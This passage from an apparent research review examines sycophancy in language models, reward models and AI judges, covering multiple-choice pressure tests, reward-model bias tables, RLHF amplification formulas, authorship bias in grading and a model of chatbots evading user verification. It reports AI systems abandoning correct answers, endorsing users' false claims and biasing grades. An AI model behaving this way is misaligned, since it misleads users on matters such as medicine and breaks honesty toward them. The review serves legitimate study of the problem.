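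*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) put 22 language models in a similar position. The models answered 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time after the user confidently claimed that a particular wrong option was correct. On medical questions, the user claimed to be an experienced physician. GPT-4 adopted the wrong option 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. GPT-5 adopted it 4% of the time. These figures mix sycophancy with reasonable deference. Experienced physicians are usually right about medicine, so an uncertain model should give weight to what they say, but the experts in this test were always wrong. A model that is confident in the right answer has less reason to defer, which may explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

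A classifier can also reproduce its annotators' biases without being sycophantic. A toxicity classifier trained on one group's judgements gives a comment the same score whoever reads it. A film recommender gives different users different results, but it is supposed to predict each user's taste, so matching that taste makes it more accurate. It would be sycophantic if it also estimated a documentary's reliability and gave higher estimates to viewers who already agreed with the film.

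### The same model as adviser and judge

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared how models treat a disagreement when answering a user and when grading answers. They took a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and a conflicting answer from another model. In one version, the model received the conflicting answer as the user's objection in a second turn of the conversation. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one.

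The models endorsed the conflicting answer more often when a user raised it as an objection. They were more likely to give way when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed them more than formal requests to assess an alternative.

Some of the extra switching may be justified, since an objection also shows that a person disagrees. The original answer was also wrong about half the time, so switching often corrected a mistake. Even so, the same model treated the same pair of answers differently when it was defending one than when it was judging both, which again supports the role view.

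### Reward models that prefer agreement

The best-known early evidence that human comparisons favour agreeable answers comes from a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. According to Celebi and colleagues, the study analysed about 15,000 human comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in five reward models, four of them close to the best available. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the prompt contained no opinion, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt.

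| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. Because of the filter, ignorance can't explain the errors in the first column. Agreement with the suggestion doesn't explain all the errors either, because in the second column a correct suggestion sometimes led a reward model to abandon an answer it had ranked first.

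Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They found the direction in the model's internal activity that separated agreement from disagreement, then subtracted it before the model computed a score. The same method reduced biases towards long answers, confident wording and particular positions in a list. But it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. A reward model should favour agreement when the user is correct, and the two kinds of agreement seem to share much of their internal representation.

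### How training amplifies the preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such a reward does to a chatbot. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealized version of this training, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developers optimize. For a prompt that contains a false belief, this gives

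new odds of agreeing = old odds × (mean of e^(βr) among agreeing answers) / (mean of e^(βr) among correcting answers).

Suppose that before training, the model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and correcting answers get 0. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. A model that starts at 1% reaches only about 3% with β = 1. A model that is already confident of the truth therefore has some protection.

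Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user who suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

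They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user who is wrong. In the example, a penalty of 1 exactly cancels the advantage. In practice, developers would need a reliable detector of agreement, and training would tend to exploit the detector's mistakes, much as it exploits a reward model's.

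### Where in training sycophancy arises

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the human preferences behind the reward. Two papers from late 2026 complicate that account.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models first go through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn from example answers, and then preference training. The paper measured how often a model gives up a right answer under pressure, how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and how often it validates users or accepts their framing when giving advice. The table averages the results over the three models.

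| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Siding with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The pretrained models already leaned well towards the user on the opinion test, where 50% would be neutral. This is plausibly because they learned to continue texts, and people who describe their politics in a text usually go on to express matching opinions. If so, the models' agreement is imitation and does not come from training on human approval.

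Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each final model's internal activity that increased sycophancy when they strengthened it, and they measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test scores, because preference training contrasts two answers, and one contrast may not have the same effect as one example to imitate. In all three models, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

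Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger chatbots that had already been through preference training. Human preferences could therefore have entered at the earlier stage, through another company's model.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the preference data directly. They used an automatic grader to judge whether the user's claim deserves agreement and then to rate how far each answer agrees. In three datasets of human comparisons, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The two answers were often equally agreeable.

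Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the margin is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that people simply reward flattery. But there are large exceptions. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, the margin was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values from five countries, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of invalid claim. The margin seems to depend a good deal on who votes and what question they are asked.

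The instructions given to an automatic judge can also introduce sycophancy. The researchers had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model with each of 20 such rubrics, and again with rubrics that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones. They had picked these values because they expected this effect, and values chosen at random gave mixed results.

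The largest effect required no training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

These results are more compatible than the titles suggest. If rewards favour agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts with a false belief, they favour correction on most of the rest. Training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, with little net change. Preference data can cause sycophancy, and in Shapira and colleagues' comparison a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before. But in the three models whose whole training is open to inspection, most of the sycophancy was present before training on preference data.

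### Judges that respond to authorship

Language models that grade a text also respond to who supposedly wrote it. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three current models rated the writing in four of the author's own documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename varied. It was neutral, named a person ("Sergey" or "Chen"), or named a chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each model rated every version 152 times.

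On average, GPT-6.1 Sol scored documents 0.09 points lower with a chatbot's name than with neutral and human names. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. Some effects on single documents were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.75 points higher with the name "Claude" than with rival chatbots' names, and another 0.56 points lower, so an audit that reported only the average could miss most of the bias.

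Other studies found more consistent preferences. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown source. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that labels shifted choices towards writing labelled as human by 34.3 percentage points among AI judges and 13.7 among people.

A model that grades a text differently depending on its supposed author is biased, but usually not sycophantic, because that author isn't the person receiving the grade. However, if a student uploads an essay called "Document_from_Sergey" and asks for a mark, the name identifies the person receiving it, and a higher mark flatters him. In both cases, the fix is to remove the name before grading. Unlike a doctor's opinion in a referral note, the author's name should add nothing to an assessment of style, because the model has the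 whole text.

### A sycophantic grader or a mislabelled one

A reward model may pick up a user's opinions from the message it reads, but the user never sees its score. The score goes to a training algorithm, which has no opinions to flatter. If sycophancy is defined strictly, as requiring a listener, the reward model makes another model sycophantic without being sycophantic itself. If labelers preferred the agreeable answers, the reward model also predicted its labels correctly, and the fault lies in using labels that record approval as a proxy for the quality developers wanted.

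The fix depends more on the source of the error than on the word used for it. When the labels favour agreement, developers have to change who compares the answers or what the raters are asked to judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If the labels are sound, the reward model may still have learned a shortcut. Users are right about many things, so agreement often correlates with quality in the data, as the ruler did with malignancy. The remedy is then to add comparisons in which the user is wrong and the preferred answer corrects them.

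Developers can also inspect what a grader has learned if its design permits. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. Its training comparisons came from a language model following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. Requiring undesirable behaviours to have weights of zero or less reduced the influence of users' stated opinions.

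Repairing the grader may not be enough. In the economic model of *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), nobody rewards agreement, but a company wants its chatbot to look reliable, and users check surprising answers more often. If the company advertises high enough precision, answers close to what users already believe serve it better because users check them less. If users instead check all answers equally often, the chatbot in this model exaggerates rather than becoming honest. The result is theoretical, but it describes an incentive that relabelling would not remove.

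The concept of sycophancy is most useful for designing tests. A reward model can do well on thousands of questions that contain no opinions, and its bias appears only when someone adds an opinion to the prompt and changes nothing else. The same test works on a classifier that reads referral notes.

### Motive and perception

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object to the word "sycophancy" because it suggests insincerity in pursuit of favour. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may have no such motive, and tests that challenge answers this way don't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. Batzner and colleagues recommend the terms "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for studies that measure only a model's outputs.

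The objection is a fair criticism of the word "sycophancy", but it does little to weaken the three conditions. None of them mentions a motive, so the referral-note classifier can meet them without having one. "Agreeableness bias" would arguably be a better name for what reward models do.

Their second criticism is that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic, although the term describes behaviour meant to win human approval. Asking users would show whether they feel flattered, but it could easily miss the harm. Celebi and colleagues summarize experiments with 1,604 participants in which sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right, and people rated sycophantic assistants higher for satisfaction and trust. A user told that their mole is harmless also can't easily tell that the answer would have been different if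 they had sounded worried.
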